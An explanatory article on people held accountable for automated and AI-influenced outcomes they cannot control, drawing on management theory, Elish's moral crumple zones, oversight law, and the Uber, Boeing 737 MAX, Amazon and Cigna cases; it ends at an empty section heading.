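# Accountability Without Authority: People Held Responsible for AI-Influenced Outcomes They Cannot Control

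## What it means to be accountable without authority

Accountability without authority is the position of a person who must answer for an outcome but has little or no power to decide it. The arrangement is older than computers, and management writers were already arguing about it in the 1940s. Automation creates it when an organisation hands all or part of a decision to a machine but still holds a person responsible for the result. The best-known cases of this kind come from nuclear plants, cockpits and cars, and artificial intelligence (AI) has brought the same arrangement into offices.

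A hypothetical bank uses an AI system to screen accounts for fraud. Each day one employee receives 300 flagged accounts, and the system recommends freezing half of them and releasing the other half. To review them all in an eight-hour day, the employee has 96 seconds per account, without breaks. The bank freezes the account of a customer who has done nothing wrong, and the customer's rent payment bounces. The bank's records list the employee as the person who made that decision, as they do for every account the employee reviews.

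### The terms

Ordinary speech would call the reviewer "responsible" and leave it there, which runs several things together.

*Accountability* is the duty to explain an outcome and to bear consequences for it. The reviewer has this duty. *Authority* is the recognised right to decide or to change a decision, and it counts only if the person can use it without penalty. A reviewer who may reject the system's recommendation but loses a bonus for doing so too often has less authority than the role formally gives them. *Ability* covers the skill, time, information and tools that a person needs to act well. *Control* is actual influence over the outcome. It requires both authority and ability, but a person who has both may still lack control because they neglect to check the recommendation. *Liability* is accountability that the law enforces through damages or punishment.

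"Responsibility" has at least three senses. The reviewer's click froze the account, so the reviewer is causally responsible, along with the engineer who set the system's threshold and the manager who set the quota of 300. Moral responsibility means deserving blame, which usually depends on whether the person knew enough, and was free enough, to have done otherwise. Legal responsibility is whatever a court or regulator assigns under its rules, and it can differ from the other two. For instance, an employer often has to pay for harm that an employee does at work even when the employer was not at fault. Proof that the reviewer clicked "freeze" therefore establishes causal responsibility but does not settle moral or legal responsibility.

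### Should authority match responsibility?

Managers have long had a rule that authority and responsibility should match, and arrangements like the bank's break it. The rule goes back at least partly to Henri Fayol, a French mining engineer who ran a large mining company from 1888 to 1918 and published his principles of management in 1916. Fayol defined authority as the right to give orders and the power to exact obedience. *General Principles of Management (Henri Fayol)* (Zan, 2011) summarizes his view that responsibility is the natural consequence of authority and that "wheresoever authority is exercised responsibility arises".

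In that sentence, Fayol was warning people with power that they must answer for how they use it. He did not say there that organisations should give authority to the people they hold responsible. According to the management reference site HRM Guide, he was complaining about senior civil servants, who he thought exercised authority without responsibility. The bank reviewer, by contrast, has responsibility without authority.

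Later writers stated the two-way rule more plainly. Lyndall Urwick, a British management theorist, wrote in 1943 that authority and responsibility should have the same scope and be equal at every level of an organisation. Chester Barnard, an American telephone executive turned theorist, attacked the idea in a review two years later. Haruki Iino (飯野, 1975) reconstructed the exchange in *バーナード対アーウィック* ("Barnard versus Urwick"). A company can make a salesman responsible for sales, Barnard argued, but it cannot give him authority to make a customer buy. He thought most jobs resemble this one, and that a good manager is someone who knows how to get people to do what he cannot command. In his view, Urwick had confused the authority to command with the authority to act, which includes persuading and selling.

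Urwick replied that customers are outside the organisation, so the company has no authority over them to pass on. He added that no one really makes a salesman answer for a particular customer's whims, so long as he is doing his job overall. Harold Koontz, co-author of a standard American textbook, defended the rule similarly. He argued that a sales manager answers for running the sales force as well as possible, and has authority over the people and money this requires.

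Iino sides with Barnard, who seems right on the narrow point that many people fairly answer for results they cannot bring about by giving orders. But Barnard conceded that nobody can fairly answer for a specific act of a third party without authority to command that party. His salesman also keeps a good deal of control that the reviewer has lost. The salesman can choose whom to visit and change his pitch, and if Urwick is right, he answers for his work as a whole and not for each refusal. The reviewer answers for each of 300 accounts separately and cannot influence the fraud model through persuasion. Barnard's attack still leaves a weaker rule about control, that people should not have to answer for more than they can influence.

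Engineers who work on highly automated cars have developed something close to that weaker rule. They relate ability, authority, control and responsibility, using the last word in roughly the sense that "accountability" has here. Ability makes control possible and authority makes it permissible. The prospect of having to answer gives the person a reason to exercise it. The quantities should then stand in this order:

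responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

People should be responsible only for what they have the authority to decide, and should have authority only over decisions they are able to handle. An arrangement is consistent if it respects both limits, if control lies with a party that has enough ability and authority for it, and if whoever had more control carries more of the responsibility. Otherwise it is inconsistent. In the most extreme inconsistency, the machine does the entire task and the person keeps all of the responsibility.

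Suppose the bank reviewer can properly examine, and if necessary reverse, 15 of the day's 300 recommendations. The AI system in effect decides the other 285. A consistent arrangement would hold the reviewer responsible for roughly those 15 and the people behind the system responsible for the rest. These numbers are only a guide, because people describe shares of responsibility in words before an accident and tend to use percentages only in the lawsuits that follow.

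The same framework separates authority over a decision from authority to change who decides what. The reviewer may be free to release account 212 but have no right to ask for 100 accounts a day instead of 300, or to take a whole class of customers away from the AI system. Designers and managers decide these matters before the day begins, and investigators reopen them after something has gone wrong, so the reviewer can rarely correct the mismatch.

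Designers sometimes knowingly choose an inconsistent arrangement. In HAVEit, a European Union project on highly automated vehicles, the car could brake by itself in an emergency when the driver would react too slowly, but the driver kept the right to override it. By the engineers' own ordering, this gave the driver more authority than ability. They accepted it because liability and regulatory law at the time required that a driver always be able to overrule the automation.

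### Time, information and power

A person in the reviewer's position can lack control because they lack time, information, or power. Time and information are parts of ability. Power here means authority the person can use in practice, not just formal authority.

Time is the easiest constraint to measure. If a reviewer receives 300 recommendations in an eight-hour day and a proper check takes ten minutes, she can check 48 and must take the other 252 on trust. In *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) argue that drivers and other operators may fail to act when they have too little time, even if they understand the situation completely. They suggest that it may be unwise to blame such people merely because they had full authority. This is a cautiously worded argument, not an experimental result, but it counters the very common inference that someone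 who had the right to stop an outcome could have stopped it.

Inagaki and Sheridan use a scheme from the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, who divides awareness of a situation into noticing the critical facts, understanding what they mean, and foreseeing what will happen next. Missing information could cause the bank reviewer to fail at any of these. The screen may show a risk score but not the transfers that produced it, or a large transfer but not that the customer has just sold a car. The file may not show that the rent is due tomorrow. Extra time does not help the reviewer if the missing fact is unavailable.

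Time and information cannot make up for a reviewer's lack of power. Suppose the reviewer has an hour for each account and a complete file, and clearly sees that a freeze is a mistake. The account will still stay frozen if a release needs a supervisor's signature that never comes. It may also stay frozen if the bank counts every override (a decision to depart from the system's output) against the reviewer at the end of the year.

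An improvement that an organisation announces may not give people any more authority. A bank that adds a panel explaining each recommendation, for example, supplies some information but no authority, and reading the panel uses up part of the 96 seconds.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system does harm, people often blame a human operator who had only limited control over it. She took the term from car design, where a crumple zone is the part of the car's body that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the operator takes the blame, and the public, at least, looks no further.

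A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but in Elish's account a moral crumple zone protects the technology, while the operator closest to it takes the blame. The machine keeps its reputation for soundness, and by extension so do the designers and managers whose influence on the outcome was harder to see because it ran through the machine. This can happen without anyone intending it, though Elish allows that someone might.

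Elish thinks this differs from scapegoating because the structure of the system largely directs the blame, which an accuser would otherwise have to do. Her clearest illustration is the certification of autopilots. Under the certification standards, an autopilot is working correctly as long as the pilot gets a specified amount of time to take over. If an accident then results from the interaction between software and pilot, which no certificate covers, the software has still met its standard, and the pilot is the only component left that could have malfunctioned.

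The bank can also blame the reviewer without any malice. Suppose it has tested its fraud model and found that it performs within the accepted error rate. The bank can then treat a wrongly frozen account as a normal error that human review exists to catch, and conclude that the model is fine and the reviewer made a mistake.

Elish does not think every automated system works like this. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine that delivered massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. When a technician quickly entered a particular incorrect series of commands, the machine could release radiation while indicating that it had delivered none, and the technician would then give another dose. The press blamed the computer, and the lawsuits went to the manufacturer. Elish points to how slowly the facts emerged. The accidents became public nearly two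 years after the first overdose, when investigators had already blamed the manufacturer. Technicians could tell that something was wrong only if patients reported pain, and the machine had plainly failed to work as designed. Elish argues that the automation did work as designed in the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447, where the operators took the blame.

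Elish chose a handful of accidents to explain a concept, not to test one, and so few cases cannot establish how often this happens. She writes about blame in the press and in public opinion, mainly in the United States. She leaves legal liability aside, although she suspects that public perceptions influence formal proceedings through media coverage and official reports. She accepts that it is reasonable to hold humans accountable, and does not claim that operators are innocent or that machines should be held accountable instead. She objects that "human error" generally means the operator's error and not the designer's.

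A moral crumple zone differs from a *responsibility gap*, a harm for which nobody fairly bears responsibility. Suppose the developer of the fraud model tested it carefully, the bank allowed ample time for review, and the reviewer read the whole file, but the model froze the account for a reason none of them could have foreseen. Blaming any of them may then be unfair, though philosophers dispute whether such gaps exist. In a crumple zone, some people do fairly bear part of the responsibility, such as the manager who chose 300 accounts a day, but they escape blame.

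Elish draws on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who in 1996 listed four barriers to accountability in computing: spreading work across too many people, accepting bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and owning software without being liable for it. Elish uses her concept to describe what happens after such barriers leave gaps, when the operator absorbs the responsibility that nobody else has taken, rather than to explain why the gaps arise.

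The writer Dan Davies uses the term *accountability sink* for an arrangement that leaves no one answerable. Suppose the customer with the bounced rent payment calls the bank. A call-centre worker explains that the system froze the account and that call-centre staff cannot unfreeze it. The worker did not make the decision, and the people who could change it do not take calls. Somebody at the bank may well deserve to answer for the decision, so this is not a responsibility gap, but the complaint never reaches them. The same bank can also have a crumple zone, because it can name the reviewer if a regulator later asks who froze the account.

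## How rules keep a person responsible after control has moved

An organisation can put someone in the reviewer's position without planning to. Suppose that before the bank bought its fraud model, an analyst chose which accounts to examine, took as long as each one needed and decided whether to freeze it. The bank's procedures made whoever approved a freeze answerable for it, which was reasonable. Now the model scores every account overnight, and a person only approves or rejects its recommendations. That person is still answerable under the old rule, because it stays in force until someone decides to change it.

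Other people now make the choices that shape most outcomes. The developer's engineers choose the model's training data and the patterns it treats as suspicious. The bank's buyers choose which model to buy. A manager sets the score above which an account joins the queue. If the manager lowers that threshold and the queue grows from 300 accounts to 600, the reviewer has 48 seconds per account instead of 96, but her duty for each account stays the same.

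These choices are also harder to connect to a particular harm. The manager set the threshold months ago for thousands of accounts. The reviewer's approval is recorded with a name, a time and an account number, so anyone investigating a complaint will find it first.

### The pilot in command

In the United States, federal rule 14 CFR 91.3 makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the operation of an aircraft and the "final authority" over it. Elish notes that the rule has stayed the same for decades. It gives one person both the responsibility and the authority, as the old management principle requires. It is also useful because the crew and the airline need to know who has the last word in an emergency.

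But the rule does not ensure that the pilot can use this authority. In earlier aircraft, the pilot's movements were linked directly to the mechanical movements of the plane. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, such as a modern Airbus, the pilot gives inputs to a computer, which controls the plane. In the mode Airbus calls Normal Law, the computer overrides any input that would stall the plane (make its wings lose lift). If the computer loses a sensor reading it needs, the plane can switch to Alternate Law, which gives the pilots primary control and removes the stall protection.

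An American captain flying an Airbus is the final authority in both modes, even though the computer can override her inputs in the first, and in the second she takes over a plane that has just lost some of its instruments. Engineers decided years earlier when the plane would switch modes and what the pilots would see and hear when it did. The airline decided how much the pilots would practise for the switch. In Elish's view, control has spread across all these people while responsibility has stayed with the pilot.

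She adds that courts have consistently based liability on the pilot's authority. Her source for this is from 1983, a few years before the first fly-by-wire airliner, so it is weak evidence of how courts treat accidents in such planes.

Certification strengthens the effect of the rule. On Elish's reading, once an autopilot has given the pilot the specified time to take over, "pilot error" is the remaining label for a failure in how the two interact. Jerome Lederer, a leading figure in accident investigation, objected to that label in 1974 and wanted investigators to use categories that recorded how people and machines interact, such as pilot error induced by the aircraft's design.

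Investigators can record factors that the certificate does not. The French report on Air France Flight 447 listed the crew's training and the feedback they got from the plane's systems alongside their responses. Certification makes it easy to record a failed interaction as the pilot's failure, but does not require it. Elish also says that she is not arguing against automation, which has made flying significantly safer.

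### Human oversight of government algorithms

Lawmakers have built a similar role into rules for AI. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) collected 41 laws, bills, guidance papers and other documents from around the world that call for a person to oversee government algorithms. He uses "oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision, as when a judge decides whether to follow a risk score.

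Twenty of the 41 restrict decisions made "solely" by machines. The best known is Article 22 of the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, which gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to such decisions if they are significantly affected. Green points out that, at least by the letter of these laws, any nominal human involvement is enough to escape the restriction. This gives organisations a reason to create jobs like the bank reviewer's, whether or not the person in the job can achieve anything. Twelve of these laws also let people ask for a human to reconsider a decision, but the decision may already have done harm by then, and many people will not know that they can ask.

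Another 14 documents stress human discretion. Ten of them concern risk-scoring tools used in American criminal justice and child welfare. One tool, COMPAS, predicts whether a defendant will be arrested within two years. Its developer, Northpointe, acknowledged that the tool can make mistakes and wrote that staff should override it "as appropriate". The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin accepted the use of risk scores in sentencing, reasoning that judges remain free to decide how much weight to give them. Both Northpointe and the courts rely on people who did not build the tools to deal with possible errors.

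The remaining seven documents require "meaningful" oversight, because their drafters saw that a person can rubber-stamp what the machine produces. None defines "meaningful" precisely. Green finds three requirements in them: the overseer must have the competence and authority to disagree, must understand how the algorithm works, and must weigh all the relevant information instead of relying on the algorithm. Adequate time is not on the list, though a reviewer with 96 seconds could hardly weigh all the relevant information.

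Green's first objection to all this is that most of the evidence suggests people cannot do the job. They often defer to automated advice even when other evidence contradicts it, a tendency called automation bias. Police officers in London who used live facial recognition judged the computer's matches to be correct about three times as often as they were. American judges often depart from the algorithm, but typically to detain people it recommended releasing, and their departures are often harsher for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score.

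The judges' record complicates matters because they plainly have authority and use it. Whether extra detention is a mistake depends partly on how much one trusts the algorithm's recommendation, but treating people with the same score differently is harder to defend. On the other side, Green cites an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff were able to override many of its errors. So people can sometimes oversee an algorithm well, but a policy that merely assumes they will provides no way of knowing when they do.

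Green's second objection follows from his first. If overseers cannot catch the errors, a rule that requires an overseer makes a faulty algorithm look safe. It also lets vendors and agencies shift accountability for harm onto the lower-level staff who operate the algorithm. The regulation thus creates Elish's moral crumple zone before any harm occurs. This account of the incentives is plausible, but a survey of policy documents cannot show how often agencies shift blame this way. The 41 documents are also not a random sample. Green found them by searching for recent laws and following academic and news coverage, and he chose the American risk tools because they were controversial. He also wrote before the EU adopted its AI Act, which contains detailed oversight duties.

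Green proposes that institutions should have to justify both using an algorithm and relying on human oversight before they do either. He does not want to ban governments from using algorithms or to leave decisions to machines without oversight. An agency would first explain in writing why an algorithm is appropriate for the decision. It should not use one that violates fundamental rights, suits the task badly or cannot be trusted, even with a person watching. The agency would also have to produce evidence that its planned form of oversight works and that the algorithm improves human decisions. It would then publish this justification, and it could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved the justification.

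Before launch, the bank could run such a test by mixing accounts it knows to be innocent into the queue, with wrong recommendations to freeze them, and counting how many of these errors reviewers catch with 96 seconds per account. If they caught few, the bank could no longer cite human review as its safeguard and would have to change the quota, improve the model or drop the plan. The bank would have to prove that review works before any customer was harmed, whereas now the reviewer has to defend herself afterwards. A good result could go out of date as soon as a manager lowered the threshold, so the bank would need to repeat the test whenever conditions changed.

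### Signing off AI's work in companies

*Accountability by design in the agentic organization*, McKinsey's advice to companies that use AI agents, divides responsibility between users and builders. The user "owns" the outputs and answers for oversight and compliance, while the people who build, train or tune the system answer for its accuracy and guardrails. In one example, marketing managers at an online retailer approve AI-generated emails. Suppose one of those emails promises a discount that does not exist. The manager who approved it owns the output, but the builders were responsible for accuracy. Holding both responsible is sensible, but somebody still has to divide the blame, and the manager's approval is much easier to prove than a flaw in how the builders tuned the system.

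A dispute at Amazon shows how this can happen with software. In early March 2026 the company's shopping site had several outages, including one of about six hours in which customers could not check out or see prices. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) relays a Financial Times report about an email from Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president. According to that report, junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off their AI-assisted changes. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* presented the rule as fact, but Amazon said reports of new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools were false.

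There is more evidence that Amazon tightened its checks in some form. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, cites internal documents obtained by CNBC in which Treadwell wrote that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established, and that Amazon would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the retail site. NDTV, drawing on Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" across 335 critical systems, with two reviews before engineers could deploy a change. If the two-review rule applied to every change, regardless of how an engineer had made it, it would be compatible with Amazon's denial.

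If a company adopted the sign-off rule as the Financial Times reported it, the senior engineer could refuse a change or send it back, but she would not control how many changes arrived. Lukasz Olejnik, a security consultant whom Rogelberg interviewed, warned that AI assistants produce more code faster and may disrupt the way companies check it. If managers kept the same release dates while the volume doubled, the engineer would be in much the same position as the bank reviewer, despite her seniority.

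Amazon attributed one outage to user error, although by its own account an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. It called the cause "unrelated to AI" and said its systems had let the error spread further than they should have. The engineer did make a mistake, and perhaps could have checked the advice, but "user error" leaves out whoever let the wiki go out of date and whoever gave the tool access to it. This is at most a partial crumple zone, because Amazon also faulted its own systems, updated its guidance, and did not name the engineer in its statement.

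In October 2026 Amazon revised its guideline for software engineers. Terkowitz (2026) writes in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* that the outcome matters most, whichever tools an engineer uses. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* that Terkowitz told engineers that if AI does not help their work, "that is a finding, not a failing", and that they should document why and take it to their manager. Terkowitz also called it "deeply flawed" to judge productivity by counting tokens, the units of text that AI models process.

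Yet he encouraged managers to compare the lightest and heaviest AI users on their teams, and to find out why the lightest use it so little and whether the heaviest produce correspondingly more. An Amazon engineer is therefore responsible for the outcome and formally free not to use the AI tool. Whether she has real authority to make that choice depends on what happens after she explains it to her manager. Some employees evidently thought usage counted. They had reportedly been running AI agents on meaningless tasks to climb an unofficial leaderboard, which Amazon scrapped in May.

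### When the person could have checked

It can be fair to hold someone accountable for what an AI system produces. Hron's *AI Is Taking Action. No One Is Accountable* (2026) describes a growing mismatch in professional work, in which AI does more of the work while the lawyer remains accountable for it. Hron is chief technology officer of Thomson Reuters, which sells AI tools to lawyers, so he has a commercial interest in the problem. He may be right about systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, but one familiar mistake doesn't involve this mismatch.

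Courts have sanctioned lawyers for filing briefs that cited cases an AI tool had invented. A lawyer can normally look up every cited case before she files, and this rarely takes more than a day. She can discover that a case does not exist without understanding how the AI system works, and she can delete the citation without anyone's permission. Her accountability therefore matches her control, and she has little reason to complain if she is sanctioned for not checking. A junior lawyer whose boss hands her the brief ten minutes before the deadline has a better excuse.

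But the match depends on the task. Suppose the same lawyer's firm uses an AI system to choose which of 200,000 documents to hand to the other side, and she signs a statement that the selection is complete. She could read a sample of the rejected documents to estimate how many the system had wrongly left out, but she would have to read the rest of the rejected documents to find out which ones.

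## When there is no time to intervene

A driver whose automated car is heading for a pedestrian has only seconds to act. Events set that limit, and nobody can extend it once the emergency has begun, so a designer can give the driver more time only in advance, for instance with an earlier warning. In routine review, such as the lawyer's 200,000 documents, the limit comes from a quota or deadline that somebody chose. Most of these cases could wait another ten minutes without harm, and a manager can allow more time on any working day.

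### Seconds in an emergency

A *handover* is the moment when an automated system passes control to a person. Suppose a car is driving itself at 45 mph while its driver reads a message, and an alarm sounds because a lorry has stopped ahead. The driver has to notice the alarm, look up, and understand that the lorry has stopped and that there is a car in the next lane. Then she has to choose between braking and swerving, and move her foot or turn the wheel. The car travels 66 feet in every second this takes, and it needs more time to slow down afterwards.

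Researchers usually measure takeover time from the alarm to the driver's first real steering or braking input. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies and found an average of about 2.7 seconds, during which a car at 45 mph travels roughly 180 feet. Averages for different experimental conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent, and more slowly when they were holding a device or looking away from the road.

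These are group averages, so individual drivers vary more. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a simulator to take back control when there was no emergency, and the drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds. Someone under no pressure has little reason to hurry, so 26 seconds is a poor estimate of how long people take to react to danger. But a designer who relies on a handover has to allow for slow drivers as well as average ones.

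A driver can take over quickly but badly. In *Take Over! How Long Does It Take to Get the Driver Back into the Loop?* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues gave some drivers five seconds of warning and others seven. The drivers with less warning reacted sooner but generally handled the situation worse. A driver can grab the wheel before she knows which way to turn it, so takeover time may not include all the time she needs to understand the situation and choose a response.

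### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself. An Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to monitor it and take over in an emergency. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB investigates transport accidents but does not assign fault or legal liability.

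The car's data and cameras give this sequence:

| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Driving at about 44 mph | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg about 350 feet ahead and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches between "vehicle" and "other"; system predicts no conflict | Looking down |
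| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as an unknown object partly in the lane; plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and begins a plan to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when the operator steers | Starts to steer |

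The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

Uber's software did not allow for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. It also discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it reclassified the object. The sensors followed Herzberg across the road, but the software kept reclassifying her and never correctly predicted her path.

Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began. When the alarm sounded, she had 0.2 seconds left, less than a tenth of the average takeover time in the experiments. Uber was in effect relying on her to spot the danger without warning. If the permitted braking could not prevent a collision, the software would not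 brake hard just to reduce the impact.

The car's original equipment might have done better. Volvo had fitted a collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The companies said Volvo's and Uber's radar used the same frequencies, and that the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked at 1.4 seconds. The car missed her in 17 versions and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

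Volvo had an interest in this result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a moving dummy, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly. By December 2018 Uber had changed its radar frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system would take priority, so the technical obstacle was evidently solvable.

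The case against the operator is strong. Uber had trained her for three weeks and forbade operators to use phones. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. Her phone streamed a television show for the whole trip, and while the car was moving she spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards where she had put it. On the first loop, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same section of road. She told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no such use.

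An attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to detect Herzberg and begin to respond, according to the NTSB. The lower figure allows for a bend in the road, where drivers do not usually scan beyond their lane. An operator who first saw Herzberg as the car left the bend, 3.9 seconds before impact, could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds.

That is less than the 2.7-second average from the takeover studies, but drivers in many of those studies were doing something else when they had to take over. Uber's operator was supposed to be watching the road already, with her hands over the wheel and her foot over the brake. She was short of time mainly because she had looked away. Even braking too late to stop would have made the impact less severe. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, and it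 named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause.

The NTSB also found that Uber had made such a lapse more likely. People are very poor at watching for rare failures and tend to pay less attention as a system becomes more reliable. This is called *automation complacency*. Uber's cars had travelled this route about 50,000 times. Until autumn 2017, each car carried a second employee, who noted unusual events and could have noticed a hazard or a distracted colleague. Uber then combined the two jobs, which let it run more cars.

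Uber had cameras pointed at its operators but rarely reviewed the footage. It knew that operators broke its phone rule, because it had caught 18 of them in the 11 months to February 2018. It dismissed nine and retrained the rest. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's footage before the crash, and Uber had rewarded her for her performance in late 2017. The company had no safety division and no formal safety plan. After the crash, it restored the second operator and installed cameras that alert an operator who looks away for several seconds.

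The NTSB described the operator's distraction as both deliberate and a typical effect of automation complacency. These descriptions are compatible. Anyone's attention may drift during a dull task, but putting on a television show goes further. She controlled whether she watched the road, but not the braking delay, the disabled Volvo equipment or the decision to send her out alone.

Prosecutors pursued only the operator. In March 2019, the county attorney reviewing the case, Sheila Polk, found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable, eight months before the NTSB adopted its findings about the company. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser charge, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family, and Arizona suspended the company's permission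 to test automated cars.

### The four seconds assumed for the 737 MAX

Aircraft manufacturers also have to make assumptions about how quickly a pilot will react. Boeing's assumption for the 737 MAX proved wrong in two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. The plane had new software, MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated the nose was too high. In both accidents a single sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly.

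Boeing assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake, pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. But the US House transportation committee reported in *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that one of Boeing's test pilots had needed more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic.

The crews also faced a more confusing situation than the one Boeing had tested. In a separate 2019 report on these assumptions, the NTSB found that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the unwanted nose-down movement but not the sensor failure behind it. On the accident flights, the failed sensor set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. The crews also had warnings of unreliable airspeed and altitude, and had to work out which of these was the real problem. Boeing's tests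 had mostly covered the last two steps of a handover, choosing and acting, and made the earlier steps, noticing and understanding, too easy.

The first crew, on Lion Air Flight 610, had several minutes to intervene, but only in short stretches. MCAS could activate again five seconds after the pilots stopped correcting it, and they countered it more than 20 times before they lost control.

In Boeing's defence, pilots already had a checklist for a stabiliser (the adjustable surface on the tail) that moves when it should not. A different crew had flown the same Lion Air plane with the same fault the day before, switched off the motor that moves the stabiliser, and landed safely. But that crew had a third pilot in the cockpit, so this one success is weak evidence that every two-pilot crew could do the same.

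### Minutes in routine review

The bank reviewer has 96 seconds per account only if she works her entire eight-hour day without a break. If she takes an hour of breaks, she has 84 seconds. If she also needs 20 seconds to open each file and record her decision, she has 64 seconds to decide whether a customer has committed fraud.

She could instead divide the day unevenly, spending 30 seconds on each of 250 easy accounts and, without breaks, about seven minutes on each of the other 50. That may be enough for some decisions. But she has to know which 50 accounts deserve the extra time, and she may have to rely on the fraud model's own risk score to find them, which would make an account the model has confidently misjudged look easy.

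Health insurers set similar limits for doctors who review claims. An article on the website of PNHP, an American doctors' organisation, describes dashboards that the insurer Cigna used in early 2022, which allotted four minutes to each prior authorisation, a decision on whether to approve an expensive treatment in advance. A woman named Day recalled that the company's medical directors would message her to say they could not do a good job in that time. Even at four minutes per case, the bank reviewer could review only 120 of her 300 accounts.

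### Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim

Cigna's doctors spent far less time on some other claims. In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a Cigna system called PXDX, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Its software checks whether Cigna considers the billed test or treatment necessary for the patient's diagnosis. If so, Cigna pays. If not, the claim goes to one of the company's doctors. Former employees said these doctors signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

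Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months, which takes about 40 hours at that rate. The bank reviewer has 96 seconds, 80 times as long, and at that pace the same 121,000 claims would take 403 eight-hour days.

A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50 claims at a time, or a fifth of a second per claim. Nobody can read a medical record that fast, or even in the average of 1.2 seconds, so the average probably measures how long it takes to sign. Cigna also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many of these cases they had handled.

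Cigna (2023) said the media had misrepresented the process, which it described as simple matching software with no algorithm or artificial intelligence. By Cigna's figures, PXDX covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and automatically pays 94 percent of the claims it checks, and its denials make up less than 1 percent of all Cigna's claims. Patients have already been treated, and their doctors can resubmit a denied claim with an updated diagnosis code. Cigna also said its medical directors review claims whose codes don't match, but Alan Muney, the doctor who developed the system, told ProPublica that neither a doctor nor a nurse reviewed them.

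Whether PXDX counts as an algorithm matters little here. If matching codes needs no medical judgement, Cigna could deny the claims administratively, as it says the US government's Medicare agency does. Instead, its doctors signed letters stating that a test was not medically necessary. Many states require insurers to have a doctor review such a denial, so the signature suggested that a doctor had considered the case.

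ProPublica's main example was a $350 vitamin D test, which Cigna refused to cover although the test had confirmed a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the patient had no previously documented deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the test. Neither one case nor a low number of appeals can establish an error rate. Cigna had estimated that only 5 percent of people would appeal a PXDX denial.

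Patients sued two Cigna companies, not the doctors who signed the denials. On 31 March 2025 a federal judge in California allowed some of the plaintiffs to pursue claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition. According to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), he did so because Cigna's own requirements called for a human doctor to evaluate the need for care. He dismissed the claims that Cigna had wrongly denied benefits but let the plaintiffs amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025).

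In its court answer that May, Cigna (2025) denied that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims had broken federal benefits law. Two named plaintiffs remained by August 2026, according to a court filing, the *Joint Stipulation* (2026). On 30 October they asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million people, according to *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026). That request concerns who may sue together and does not settle whether the reviews were lawful.

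### Twice as much code to review

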